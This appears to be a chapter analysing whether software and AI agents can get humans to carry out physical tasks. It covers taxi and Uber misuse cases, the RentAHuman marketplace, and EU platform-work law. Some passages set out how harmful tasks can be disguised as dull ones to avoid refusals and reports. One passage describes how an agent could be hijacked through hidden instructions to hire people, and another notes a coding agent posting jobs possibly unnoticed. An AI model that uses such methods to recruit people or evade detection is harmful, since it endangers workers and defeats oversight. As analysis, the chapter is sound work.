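Workers would probably respond to a harmful task that looked ordinary much as they respond to ordinary paid tasks. The drivers in Seattle decided within a few seconds whether to accept a trip, based on things like the pick-up time, the price and the passenger's rating. A trip with a harmful purpose could look the same in all these respects, so there is no reason to expect drivers to turn it down more often. Cases in Russia and Ohio in which outsiders deceived drivers test this expectation.

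Hardly any of the requests workers accept are openly criminal, so their ordinary compliance is a poor guide to what they would do if they recognised that a task was harmful. The experiments suggest that many people would refuse, though not all. Many other tasks would be strange enough to make a worker uneasy but not obviously wrong, and the penalties for refusing and the need for money could lead workers to accept them.

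A dispatch system could still find the few workers who would accept an openly harmful task. Suppose only 5% would accept, and a requester offered the task to 50 workers at once. The chance that at least one would accept is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But about 47 would refuse, and if each of them had even a 10% chance of reporting the offer to the operator, the chance that nobody did would be below 1% (0.9⁴⁷). A report might also arrive before the volunteer had finished. Disguising the task avoids both the refusals and the reports, so a requester with harmful aims has a strong reason to make the work look dull.

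## Yandex Taxi and an Ohio killing: when outsiders misused the dispatch system

People outside a ride-hailing company have sometimes used ordinary requests in its app to send drivers on trips whose purpose the drivers didn't know. In Moscow in 2022, false orders sent several dozen taxis to one district and blocked a main road. In Ohio in 2024, fraudsters sent an Uber driver to the home of a man they were threatening. He thought she was one of them and shot her dead.

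### The traffic jam in Moscow

On the morning of 1 September 2022, Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest taxi service, sent several dozen drivers to pick up nonexistent passengers in Fili, a district west of central Moscow. The taxis converged on Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road into the centre, and traffic came to a standstill. Newsweek describes a video, which it could not verify, of scores of taxis stuck near the Triumphal Arch while a traffic officer tries to direct them.

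Yandex called the incident an "attempt by attackers to disrupt the service". It said it had resolved the problem in less than an hour, according to VICE's *Hackers Create Traffic Jam in Moscow by Ordering Dozens of Taxis*. Holderith (2022), in *Hacked Russian Taxi App Orders Dozens of Cabs to the Same Address*, cites Russian reports of between 40 minutes and two hours, while Hackread's *Anonymous hacked Russian Yandex taxi app causing a massive traffic jam* (2022) reports a three-hour jam. These figures may differ partly because they measure different things, since congestion can outlast the orders that caused it. Security Affairs (2022) reports that drivers spent about 40 minutes in the jam but that the street was blocked for more than two hours.

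Anonymous, a loose collective of activist hackers, claimed responsibility the next day. It said it had worked with the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer group formed at the start of the war, which confirmed this to Hackread. Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit* (2022) points out that the claim fits Anonymous's other attacks on Russian targets that year. But the claim rests on the two groups' word, and Yandex did not confirm who was behind the attack.

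Yandex said in a statement that the attackers had placed bulk orders for taxis. Some reports said instead that they had taken control of the service, and Newsweek reports that Yandex fixed a technical vulnerability afterwards. On Yandex's account, the dispatch system found drivers for the orders in the usual way. Any passenger can order a taxi to an address on Kutuzovsky Prospekt, and the harm came from the number of orders. The National Law Review compares the attack to an old tactic of activist hackers, flooding a website with so many requests that nobody else can use it.

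Yandex blocked the false orders, but too late to prevent the traffic jam. It then changed its software to detect similar attacks and promised to deal with compensation for the drivers who had arrived to find no passengers.

Holderith compares the incident to one in San Francisco earlier that year, when faulty software left several of Cruise's driverless taxis stuck at an intersection for hours until employees came and drove them away. The taxis in Moscow all had human drivers, and the road still filled with them. Each driver had a plausible address and would have had no reason to question it until they saw the other taxis.

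### The killing in South Charleston

William Brock, an 81-year-old lifelong farmer, lived near South Charleston, Ohio. On the morning of 25 March 2024, a man phoned him several times, claiming that a relative was in jail and demanding $12,000. Accounts differ on whether the relative was a nephew or a grandson. Brock testified at his trial that he asked what his grandson drove and realised from the answer that the story was a lie (Karimi, *The last time she spoke to her son*). He said the callers then began to threaten his life.

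While Brock was on the phone, Lo-Letha Toland-Hall received a request in the Uber app to collect a package from his house. She was 61, had retired from a job in tax administration and had driven for Uber for about ten years. Investigators found that the people threatening Brock, or their accomplices, had sent the request, and that she knew nothing about the calls.

Court TV's *Ohio man convicted of killing Uber driver sent to his home* (2026) describes the driver's dashboard camera footage. She talked and texted with the Uber customer, read out what sounded like instructions and said nobody seemed to be home. She waited in the car for about 30 minutes before getting out. A few minutes later she came back into view, with Brock following her and pointing a gun.

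Police later found $12,050 in an envelope in the house, and a notepad with the words "Black Acura Driver Leotha". The callers had evidently told Brock who was coming and in what car. Ride-hailing apps show customers these details to help them find the right driver, but here the details would have made an innocent driver look like part of the plot. Dayton Daily News' *83-year-old man gets 21 years to life for murder of Uber driver* (2026) adds that the callers reportedly told Brock he and his family would die unless the driver phoned to say she had the money.

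Toland-Hall was unarmed and asked only about the package. Brock took her phone, demanded to know who the callers were and would not let her leave. According to her family's lawsuit, she tried to explain that she worked for Uber. Brock shot her as she tried to get back into her car, then twice more during a struggle. The authorities say he hit her six times in all. He called the emergency services only after the shooting, and she died in surgery.

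One of the callers phoned again while police were in the house. A detective told him that the driver had been in a serious accident, and the caller promised to be there in 20 minutes but never arrived, according to ABC News' *What we know about the shooting of an Uber driver in Ohio*.

Brock argued that he had acted in self-defence. A jury convicted him of murder, felonious assault and kidnapping on 14 January 2026, and on 2 February a judge sentenced him to 21 years to life. His lawyer said he would appeal. The FBI was still investigating the callers at that point, and none of them had been arrested.

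### What Uber said and changed

In April 2024, Uber called the death "a horrific tragedy" and said it had banned the account that sent the driver and was helping investigators (Scolforo, 2024, *Uber and authorities are probing hoax calls*). In February 2026, the company told CNN it had given information to the police, and referred other questions to them.

Scammers had used Uber drivers this way before. *Alert Issued As Scammers Hire Uber Drivers To Pick Up Cash*, an April 2021 warning from the Volusia Sheriff's Office in Florida, described three cases in a month. In one, an Uber driver drove $17,500 of a 78-year-old woman's savings to Orlando and handed it to an unidentified man. The driver cooperated with detectives, who did not charge him.

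By March 2023, a year before the killing, Uber had built an alert for suspicious package trips. FOX 35 Orlando's *‘It’s sickening’: Florida seniors saved from money-stealing scam thanks to new technology* reports that the alert flagged a package from an elderly couple in Florida. Someone phoned the driver during the delivery and told him to go straight to the nearest police station, and the couple got their money back. Uber's head of security said the company had only just switched the alert on, according to SCARS Institute's *Catching On To Uber Money Collection Scams/Courier Scams* (2023), a page from a fraud victims' support organisation.

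It is not publicly known whether the alert flagged the Ohio order. The Florida driver got the warning after he had collected the package, which would have been too late for Toland-Hall. But she sat outside the house for half an hour, so a warning based on the order alone might have reached her in time.

In September 2024 Uber announced that it would check all its customers' names and phone numbers against outside databases. Customers could also upload an identity document and receive a badge that drivers see before accepting a trip. TechYes' *Uber rider verification fraud driver safety* reports that Uber had banned about 15,000 accounts with fake or inappropriate names. Uber has also extended a tool that lets drivers record their trips to all 50 US states. Better identity checks make it riskier to order a driver for a crime, because the police then have a name to investigate. But the driver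 still doesn't know why the customer wants the package, and a recording mostly helps after something has gone wrong.

Toland-Hall's estate sued Brock and five unnamed callers in 2025, asking for more than $25,000. The estate argues that the callers are liable because they could have foreseen that their scheme was likely to cause harm, according to Dayton Daily News' *Estate of Columbus Uber driver shot in Clark County* (2025). The newspaper does not list Uber among the defendants. In a separate case in Seattle, the family of another murdered driver sued Uber, alleging that it had breached a duty of care. The killers had signed up with false personal information and a prepaid phone. The parties settled in December 2025, according to *Parties Settle In Suit Alleging Uber Breached Duty Of Care* (Mealey's, 2025). The settlement does not establish that Uber was at fault, but such lawsuits give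 operators a financial reason to check the people who make requests.

### How ordinary tasks can make up a harmful plan

The fraudsters in Ohio did not have to win Toland-Hall's trust or explain who would pay her, because the request came through Uber. Law&Crime's *Man tricked by scammers into fatally shooting defenseless Uber driver* reports that she accepted what she believed was a legitimate assignment. She spoke to the customer while she waited and apparently heard nothing that made her leave.

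The company's name can also reassure the victim of a fraud. The SCARS Institute suggests that fraudsters use well-known couriers partly to make a demand for money look more official. The name didn't reassure Brock, who had already concluded that the callers were lying.

Munkittrick thought it absurd that an AI could trick the scientists who built it into acting physically on its behalf. The people tricked in these schemes knew far less about what they were part of. The fraudsters had to deceive Brock about a relative in jail, which is difficult, and they failed. With the driver, they only had to let the normal assumption stand that the package was ordinary.

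A harmful plan can therefore consist of tasks that each look ordinary. The Moscow taxi orders were harmful only because they sent several dozen cars to Kutuzovsky Prospekt at once. In Ohio there was only one task, and it was dangerous because of threats made to Brock over the phone, which neither Toland-Hall nor Uber could hear. She knew about the package and he knew about the threats, but neither knew enough to realize that the same people had deceived them both.

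This difference also affects how easily an operator can detect such a plan. The Moscow attack took place entirely within Yandex's system, so the company could detect it by looking for an unusual number of orders to one place. Uber had only a request to collect a package in Ohio, and would have had to infer the phone calls from anything odd about the order.

These cases count against the claim that workers will not serve ends they would reject if they knew about them, which is the strong version of the argument that software cannot act physically. Few drivers would knowingly spend a morning blocking a road, or go to the house of a man someone was threatening to kill. They went because these jobs looked the same on their screens as the others they accepted, as the evidence on ordinary compliance would suggest.

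Some drivers recognize such schemes. A Florida driver grew suspicious when someone offered $700 to take a package to Louisiana, and again when an 87-year-old woman who seemed to be following instructions over the phone handed over a taped-up cereal box. The driver contacted the authorities and saved her $8,000, according to Get The Coast's *Okaloosa deputies, rideshare driver save elderly woman from $8,000 scam*. ClickOrlando's *Rideshare drivers in Central Florida used as money mules in scams* (2025) describes another driver, who found $11,000 in cash in the package, told the elderly man it was a scam and called the sheriff. Both drivers could see the victim and something strange about the job, whereas the Moscow drivers had no victim to meet. Nobody knows what share of drivers notice, because a delivery that raises no suspicion may never come to light.

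### Why the damage stayed limited

The requesters were human, as far as anyone knows. Karimi links the Ohio case to the growth of AI phone fraud, and Brock said one voice sounded like his grandson's, but investigators have released no information about the callers. The cases show that drivers will carry out a task without knowing its purpose, but not that an AI system could plan such a scheme by itself, open the accounts it needed and deal with whatever went wrong.

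The fraudsters also had little control over what happened once the driver arrived. They wanted $12,000, but the scheme led to a killing and an FBI investigation instead. A requester who relies on a worker not knowing the plan can't warn the worker about dangers without revealing it, so complicated or risky jobs are hard to direct.

The effects were also local. The Moscow attack held up traffic on one road for a few hours at most. It involved enough drivers to be obvious, and Yandex could cancel the orders, fix the weakness and look for the same pattern in future. This partly supports the argument that a plan involving many people will be noticed. However, the attack was discovered only after the road was blocked, which would have been too late to stop a plan that needed only half an hour.

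Small frauds are harder to stop because each one can use a different driver, who has no chance to notice a pattern. The people who collect the money still risk being caught, because the package has to arrive somewhere. In February 2026, after an Uber driver unknowingly carried $6,000 from an 85-year-old man in Florida, detectives prepared a fake package for the next pick-up. It went to the same address, and the police arrested two men, according to ClickOrlando's *85-year-old scammed out of thousands in Uber driver scheme, Volusia sheriff says* (2026).

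Uber could close an account, but other people still tried the same fraud. News4JAX's *Scammers using rideshare drivers to steal thousands from victims* (2026) reports that a Florida sheriff's office was investigating a rising number of these frauds in January 2026, nearly five years after the warning from Volusia County.

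## RentAHuman: a marketplace where the customer may be an AI agent

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents and people can hire humans for physical tasks. Software engineer Alexander Liteplo and cofounder Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The people who misused Uber and Yandex Taxi placed orders through services meant for human customers, whereas RentAHuman invites orders from software. Its homepage slogan is "Give your AI a body", in effect an offer of the helping hands that Munkittrick thought an AI would lack.

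### From a posted task to a payment

People looking for work create a profile with their skills, location and hourly rate. A requester can search the profiles and hire someone directly, or post a task and choose from the applicants. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists deliveries, photography and attending events as typical work.

A person can post a task through a form on the website, and a program can post one through an API, much as a restaurant's software orders a courier from DoorDash. An AI agent can also connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking language models to other software. With an ordinary API, a programmer usually decides in advance which requests the program will make. An MCP server gives the model a list of tools and their descriptions, and the model can choose which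 to use as it works.

Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces the company's guide to its MCP server. The server's tools let an agent search for people, message them, post a task, accept an application and dispute a payment. In one of the guide's examples, an agent offers $35 to have a package collected from a post office. In another, it hires ten people to hold signs in Times Square for $75 each. A single task can have up to 500 workers. An agent can register an account by itself with a name and an email address.

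Paying is harder to automate. When an agent with a standard account hires someone directly, it gets a checkout link, and for some bookings, according to the guide, the person responsible for the agent pays. But API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a profile from July 2026, lists payment by card or stablecoin, a digital currency tied to the dollar, along with spending controls. Sazabi, which offers an AI agent that can connect to RentAHuman, says the agent can fund tasks and release payments unless the customer switches those tools off. A person may therefore approve every payment, or set up the account once and leave later payments to the agent.

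RentAHuman holds the money while the worker does the task and sends proof. The requester then checks the proof and releases the payment. In the guide's example of a direct hire, the worker gets the money automatically two days after the deadline if the requester does nothing. If the requester opens a dispute, the money stays frozen until RentAHuman's staff review the case.

| | Uber ride or DoorDash delivery | RentAHuman task |
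|---|---|---|
| What a requester can order | A trip, or goods from one address to another | Any task the requester describes |
| Who sets the price | The operator | The requester |
| Who chooses the worker | Dispatch software | The requester, from profiles or applicants |
| How anyone checks the work | Location tracking, and sometimes a photo, signature or PIN | The evidence that the requester asked for |
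| What happens if a worker isn't interested | Declining can lower the acceptance rate on some platforms | The worker doesn't apply |

RentAHuman supplies the payment system and a pool of people but leaves dispatch to the requester. An AI agent hiring someone there has to write the instructions, pick the person and judge the result itself. Uber and DoorDash have spent years building software for those tasks.

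### What requesters asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February 2026, which requesters had posted over the previous two weeks. The median pay was $25 per worker, and nearly 92% of the tasks allowed remote work.

The two researchers independently decided whether each task raised a security concern and, if so, what kind. They put the tasks of concern into six groups:

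| Kind of abuse | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information about places and people | 12 |
| Creating accounts for someone else to use | 8 |
| Standing in for another person, such as in job interviews | 4 |
| Faking interest on social media | 5 |
| Abusing sign-up and referral bonuses | 5 |
| Getting around login checks | 1 |

Apart from information gathering, these schemes mostly need a person's name, phone number or accounts rather than their physical presence. They are stronger evidence that software can buy human help with online fraud than that it can act physically.

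The information-gathering group contains most of the physical tasks and is the hardest to judge. It includes a request for photographs of a glacier with the location recorded, and seven requests to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The researchers were also concerned about a request to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold drink. All of these could be innocent. A request to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person is more worrying. The researchers argue that someone could use the same method to check whether a guard is on duty or a target is at home, and the worker would see only a small paid errand.

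The six groups in the paper add up to 35 abusive tasks, but the total in the tests of its safeguards is 51. Depending on which count is right, 12% or 17% of the tasks were abusive.

There is a similar problem with the figure for how well the researchers agreed. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for the first decision, whether a task raised a concern. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

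κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of tasks on which they agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. But the researchers also report disagreeing on 24 of the 303 tasks, which makes pₒ 0.921. If each of them flagged about 51 tasks, pₑ would be 0.720 and kappa would be about 0.72. With 24 disagreements, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.84 however many tasks they flagged. Agreement of 0.72 is fairly good, so the groups are a reasonable guide to the kinds of abuse on the site, though not to exactly how common each kind was.

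Dubious requests attracted many applicants. The median task drew 29 applications, while a request for new email accounts drew 87 and the one about login checks drew 79. Applying takes little effort, and some applicants may not have understood what they were offering to do. Still, the numbers fit the earlier calculation that a requester who can reach many people needs only a few who are willing.

### Why a programmatic post is not proof of an AI's choice

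Of the 303 tasks, 99 (32.7%) were posted programmatically, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The other 204 came through the website. Requesters can't easily disguise which route they used, because RentAHuman's server assigns a different type of account identifier to each route.

But the route doesn't show who decided what to ask for. A person can write twenty tasks and have a short script upload them, or tell an AI assistant exactly what to post. An agent can also post through a web browser, where its posts would look like a person's, which is why Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7% a lower bound. It is a lower bound only on automated posting, and the share of tasks that an AI chose for itself could be much smaller.

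The researchers checked the posts for signs of automation. Among programmatic posts, 42% of consecutive posts were less than a minute apart, compared with 17% among posts made on the website. One MCP account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, under display names that included "User" and "Claude". That is too fast for someone typing each task by hand, but a script posting from a list a person had written would produce the same pattern.

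Some posts listed an address beginning 127.0.0.1 for workers to send their results to. The researchers treat this as a sign that software was collecting the answers without human review. But that address always refers to the computer that opens it, so a worker using it would have sent the result to their own machine. The address suggests that nobody checked the post before it went up, and that this system could not have worked. Other posts used addresses that workers could reach.

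A few tasks look more like an agent's own idea. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently running inside a programmer's code editor, posted seven software and design jobs, possibly without the programmer noticing. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, writing "I need a body." A person could have written that as a joke. Mehta and Deshkumar call the evidence for autonomous agents suggestive and say they can't rule out a human behind these accounts.

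Workers had even less information about whether a requester was an AI. In RentAHuman's data, the requester was labelled as human for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 programmatic posts, so any reluctance to obey an AI would rarely have mattered.

### Screening the tasks

Mehta and Deshkumar found no sign that RentAHuman was moderating tasks in February. Requests for large numbers of new accounts with shared passwords stayed up throughout. The researchers wrote seven simple rules to flag tasks with features such as account creation, requests to move the conversation to another app, and low pay combined with a large number of places. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, and the researchers had judged all but one of those 52 abusive.

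This is a weak test, because the researchers wrote the rules after reading and labelling the tasks, and didn't try them on new ones. The rule about low pay and many places accounted for 34 of the 51 correct flags, and a requester could avoid it by splitting one large task into several small ones. The rules would probably stop careless fraudsters, but would do less against a requester who made a harmful errand look routine.

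The paper proposes other safeguards that the researchers did not test. RentAHuman could limit how quickly each account posts, require a person to approve risky tasks, and label posts from AI agents correctly. The companies that build agents could also stop those agents from posting certain kinds of task without a person's permission.

Another proposal would prevent requesters from closing a task without either paying or formally rejecting the people who applied. One of the researchers applied for a small job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but was not paid because the requester never accepted the application. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no worker assigned to them. Mehta and Deshkumar think it was common for requesters to get work done this way without paying, but requesters may also have closed tasks that nobody had done.

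By May 2026, RentAHuman's guide for agents described disputes, automatic payment for some workers, and an account check before an agent could create additional API keys. The company also did not let agents set up long-running data-collection programmes through its MCP server. But for some photo, video and document tasks, people still upload the finished files instead of applying, so the requester has the work before deciding whether to accept it. This could leave the same gap open.

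### Sign-ups and completed work

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026) reports more than 776,000 in July, and by early December RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised over 787,000 profiles in more than 100 countries. If the last two figures measure the same thing, growth had almost stopped. The December page has no figure for completed tasks.

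Outsiders have found reasons to doubt the site's early sign-up numbers. Landes reported in *Rent-a-Human* that when the site claimed more than 70,000 sign-ups, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. In March a badly configured database exposed 187,714 users' email addresses, according to PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails*. That is less than a third of the 660,000 people the site was advertising that month, although the leak may not have included everyone.

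The German newspaper Die Zeit investigated RentAHuman. *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by Artificial Studio, a company that sells AI tools, summarises the investigation. Christopher Helm, an independent researcher, downloaded RentAHuman's data in February and found that more than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates. Every profile showed zero bookings. Die Zeit also spoke to three people who had said publicly that a bot called Memeothy hired them. All three had contacted the bot themselves and arranged the work through messages on X.

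Artificial Studio concludes that nobody had completed a job through the site. That may overstate the case, because RentAHuman handles direct bookings separately from posted tasks, and Mehta and Deshkumar's data shows that requesters had filled some places on posted tasks, though fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places offered across the 303 tasks.

The founder's profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of the launch. Some of that may have come from the workers. Artificial Studio reports that people paid $10 a month for a verification service that promised to show them to AI agents more often. If all the revenue came from that service, it would have had 2,000 subscribers.

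Reece Rogers, a reporter for the technology magazine WIRED, spent two days on the site in February and earned nothing. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts that he lowered his rate to $5 an hour and still received no offers. He applied to listen to a podcast and post about it for $10, but heard nothing back. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to take flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. Adi could only keep contacting him, whereas Uber can withhold trips from a driver who keeps declining them.

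Many of the completed jobs were advertising. In March, Wilkins reported in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?* that holding signs in public had become the site's standard job. One man stood at Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing with a sign stating that an AI had hired him to hold it. Other posts clearly came from people, including one who wanted a stranger to collect supplements and do the laundry. By December, RentAHuman was selling sign campaigns, along with user testing, design comparisons and data collection.

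### An agent, a worker and a lobster

Wilkins also describes a job in which a language model, with some help, directed a paid worker from start to finish. In March 2026 an agent called Lobsty Klawfman, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, offered $270 for someone to release a lobster into the sea. Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, a content creator in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, took the job.

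The anonymous people who run the agent told Wilkins that it had thought of the idea itself, although they also said they discuss everything with it. They said it emailed several of about 70 candidates and chose one, and that they stepped in only a few times, to make sure the lobster would be properly looked after.

Vazquez Alvarez rented a dinghy, released the lobster and posted photographs. The agent complained publicly that they had agreed on video. He then posted underwater footage, but the agent couldn't view images or video, so the people behind it had to describe the footage. When they told it that the footage didn't show the moment of release, it reprimanded him. The instructions and complaints may have come from the model, but it couldn't check the work without human help. This limit was specific to the setup, since many language models can interpret images.

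Payment also went wrong. The agent announced that the $270 had left escrow, the account where RentAHuman holds money until a job is done, but Vazquez Alvarez wrote that he had worked for two days and not been paid. The people behind the agent told Wilkins that they had sent the money but that the site might have had a problem.

Nobody outside the project has confirmed how much the model decided, and the people who described it had an interest in making the agent seem independent. If their account is right, a language model can invent a physical task, recruit a stranger and get it done. But this was one errand with one worker, and managing staff in a business would also mean keeping people for months, arranging their shifts and dealing with their complaints.

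### What an open-ended marketplace adds

DoorDash and Waymo had to reach an agreement before a courier in Atlanta could be offered the job of closing a Waymo car's door. On RentAHuman, anyone with an account could post that job, which largely removes the protection that comes from limiting jobs to a fixed list.

An agent can also stay involved after hiring someone. RentAHuman can notify it when a worker applies or sends a message, so the agent can answer questions and change the next task based on the last one. An agent with several workers could give each one piece of a plan and, unlike the fraudsters in Ohio, adjust the pieces as results came in. Mehta and Deshkumar warn that an attacker might hijack an honest company's agent by hiding instructions in text it reads, and then use it to hire people. They saw no case of this, and none of the tasks they describe shows an agent carrying out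 a harmful plan of its own.

In practice, the large platforms are far better at getting physical work done. Many of Uber's 10.2 million drivers and couriers are a few minutes from the next passenger, while the people on RentAHuman are scattered around the world, and an unknown number of them are still looking for work. Mehta and Deshkumar's sample includes about 10 to 15 tasks posted per day after the first week, while DoorDash receives nearly 10 million orders a day.

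The weak points on RentAHuman have been choosing someone, giving them clear instructions and paying them. A shortage of willing people does not explain the poor results, since Landes reports that 30 people applied to collect a parcel for $40 and the job still went undone. Uber, by contrast, struggles when too few drivers accept. More capable agents could improve how RentAHuman's workers are chosen, instructed and paid, even if the site attracted no new workers.

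Trust may take longer to build. An Uber driver expects payment from Uber even if the passenger is dishonest, but a worker on RentAHuman depends on the requester to approve the result and may not know whether the requester is a person. No legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, as JURIST points out, so a worker with a claim would have to find whoever is behind the agent.

RentAHuman can remove a task or close an account, but an agent that loses its account could try to register again with a new name and email address. DoorDash's approval process would be much harder to repeat. Cutting off the agent's money would probably work better than closing its account, because a new source of funds is harder to get than a new email address.

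## The EU Platform Work Directive and warehouse quota laws

Laws written for dispatch systems mostly limit what an operator's software may do to workers. The most detailed is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Uber and Deliveroo qualify, but a warehouse whose own staff handle its orders probably doesn't. Directives bind governments, so each of the 27 member states must put this one into national law before a courier can generally rely on it against a platform.

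### What the operator must do

Articles 7 to 15 of the Platform Work Directive deal with algorithmic management. Some protect everyone who works through a platform, and others protect only those who count as employees.

| Article | What the operator must do | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Keep its automated systems away from certain kinds of personal data | Everyone, including applicants |
| 8 | Assess the risks to workers' data, ask for their views and give the assessment to employees' representatives | Everyone |
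| 9 | Explain in writing which automated systems it uses and how they reach decisions | Everyone |
| 10 | Have trained staff oversee the systems, and leave suspensions and dismissals to a person | Everyone |
| 11 | Explain decisions and review them on request | Everyone except some self-employed people whom another EU law covers |
| 12 | Assess and prevent risks to health and safety | Employees |
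| 13–14 | Consult employees' representatives before major changes to the systems, or tell employees directly if they have none | Employees |
| 15 | Deal with representatives of the self-employed, but only on data protection | Self-employed people |

Article 7 bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotions and private conversations, and from collecting any data while a worker is not working or available for work. A platform may not use its records to predict who will join a strike, or to infer someone's health, religion or migration status. It can still compare a courier's selfie with the photo on file, but it can't identify a courier by searching a database of faces.

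Article 9 requires platforms to disclose the main factors in their automated decisions, the relative importance of those factors, and how a worker's own behaviour affects the decisions. A European platform that used Lyft's scoring method would therefore have to tell drivers that the software weighs the fare against their prospects at the destination. Article 9 would not entitle a driver to see the better-paid trip that went to someone else. Platforms must give workers a short version of the disclosure by their first working day and again before any change that affects their working conditions, and a detailed version on request. Workers can also take their ratings to another platform, which makes leaving a little easier.

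Article 10 is the strictest. A platform needs enough staff to oversee its automated decisions, and they must have the training and authority to override those decisions without being punished for it. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how the decisions affect workers. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that have violated someone's rights, it must take steps to prevent a repeat, which can mean changing the system or switching it off. Any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account "shall be taken by a human being". A platform therefore can't work like Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, where software generated terminations that a supervisor could stop. Under Article 10, a person must make the decision before a worker loses their account.

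The rule may cover more than outright suspensions, because the directive's preamble treats limits on access to work assignments as a restriction of the account. Drivers in Seattle described getting no offers for up to 15 minutes after refusing too many, and each such penalty might require a human decision. But ordinary matching also leaves some drivers without offers for a while, and the directive does not clearly distinguish these gaps from penalties.

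Article 12 of the directive forbids operators from using automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on employees or endangers their health. Delivery deadlines like those that led Chinese riders to run red lights would be an obvious case. Genuinely self-employed couriers face the same danger from traffic but could not invoke the article.

A company that breaches Articles 7 to 11 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This ceiling comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

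### When software suspends a courier

Suppose a delivery platform's software flags several of a Milan courier's deliveries as fake and locks her account without anyone reviewing the case. The platform has broken Article 10 of the directive, which lets software flag an account but requires a person to decide whether to suspend it, even if the suspension is short or urgent.

The platform must also send her its reasons in writing by the end of that day, since the suspension took effect at once. It has to give her a contact person with enough knowledge and authority to discuss what happened. If she finds the reasons unconvincing, she can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

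If the suspension violated her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the original decision, or compensate her if that is no longer possible. It must also prevent a repeat, by changing the software if necessary. Read literally, the directive can require the correction before the platform's reply to a review request is due. If she is suspended on 1 March and asks for a review on 10 March, the reply is due by 24 March, but the correction is due by 15 March.

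If the platform refuses, she can go to court, and a union or another representative can help her or act for her. The judge can order the platform to hand over evidence, including confidential information about its software. The platform is not allowed to retaliate against her for complaining.

A self-employed courier who counts as a "business user" under a 2019 EU law on online platforms would have to use that law's complaint procedures instead of the review in Article 11. She would still be entitled to have a person decide whether to suspend her.

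### Whether a person really decided

A platform could try to satisfy Article 10 by paying someone to click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a similar problem on 4 April 2023, in three cases that drivers brought under the GDPR against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone.

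According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*, the court counted assigning rides as an automated decision, along with calculating prices, rating drivers, estimating the probability that a driver was committing fraud, and deactivating accounts. The court did not make Uber assign rides by hand. The drivers in the two data-access cases wanted to know how the systems treated them, so they gained a right to an explanation. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court also held that a company can't cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain its algorithms' decisions.

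The third case concerned four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that three of them received messages with no specific details of the alleged fraud, and that Uber called the decisions final. Uber argued that its risk staff had been involved, but the court concluded that their involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that the staff were qualified to judge the cases, and nobody had spoken to the drivers first.

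On this reasoning, a decision is human only if the person making it understands the case and could realistically decide differently. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied with the ruling the drivers had won, and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, Eurofound reports.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some accounts because of persistently low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found that there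 was no human intervention.

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and chances for drivers to dispute decisions (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, 2026). The regulator accepts that Uber has since stopped the violations, so Uber's account and the regulator's could both be accurate for different years.

### Four countries by the deadline

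Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the national laws the directive requires. Only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Haász (2026), a Hungarian journalist, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect.

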